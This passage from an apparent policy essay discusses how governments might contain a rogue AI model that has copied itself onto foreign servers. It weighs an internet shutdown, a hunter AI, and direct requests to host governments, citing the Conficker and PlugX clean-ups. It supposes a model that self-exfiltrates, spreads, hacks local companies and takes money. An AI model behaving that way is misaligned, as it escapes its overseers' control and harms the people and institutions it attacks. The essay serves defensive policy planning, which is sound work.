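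Another option is to shut down the global internet, but it has no central control that can turn it off. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and a government can give orders only to those on its own territory. A complete shutdown would stop copies from spreading and communicating, but they could keep running on the machines they had already reached. The people trying to find those machines would also lose their communications.

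The third is a specialised AI that would hunt the rogue model or compete with it for computing power. Its makers would have to build and test it before knowing what it would face. It would have to enter computers in many countries without permission, and if it were capable enough to defeat a frontier model, its makers might lose control of it too.

A government with a single escaped copy to deal with would do far better to telephone the host.

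### Would an unfriendly government help?

A government that would refuse every request about a stolen model has good reason to grant a request to act against a model that copied itself into its country, unless it wants the model for itself. Unlike a model the state stole, this one is outside the government's control and everyone else's. It may break into local companies, take local money and occupy chips that local researchers need. The government can also act against it without embarrassment, since none of its officers stole anything.

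There is some precedent for that kind of cooperation. In 2009, when the Conficker worm was spreading through millions of computers, the organisations that run more than a hundred top-level domains, including China's, worked to block the web addresses it used to receive instructions. Nobody was sheltering the worm, and every country had infected machines. The effort largely kept the worm's makers from using it, but a great many computers remained infected.

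The PlugX clean-up is less encouraging, because most of the governments that asked about infections on their own networks never carried it out. Governments can fail to cooperate just through inertia.

Foreign governments may also doubt the request. They might suspect that the story of an escaped model is a cover for American hacking, or that the offer of help is a way into their networks. Even in an exercise, the RAND participants couldn't easily tell a rogue AI from a foreign attack. A developer can make its account more believable by sharing its logs and a fingerprint of the model early. In a theft, revealing the fingerprint shows the thief what to disguise. That risk is usually worth taking when a model has copied itself out, because many more people need to be able to recognise it.

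The strongest reason for doubt is that a host government can switch a model off without deleting it. It could disconnect the server and then give the disk to its own researchers. It would have acquired a frontier model without spying on anyone, and the case would then be much like one in which a state holds stolen weights. American officials couldn't verify that the host had kept no copy, and a government that had always wanted such a model would be strongly tempted to keep one.

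Most governments would probably help stop a model that was attacking their own hospitals or banks, but fewer would reliably destroy the weights. The United States should first ask for the model to be disconnected, then ask separately for the weights to be destroyed, because an argument over who keeps the disk could delay the disconnection while the model was still making copies.
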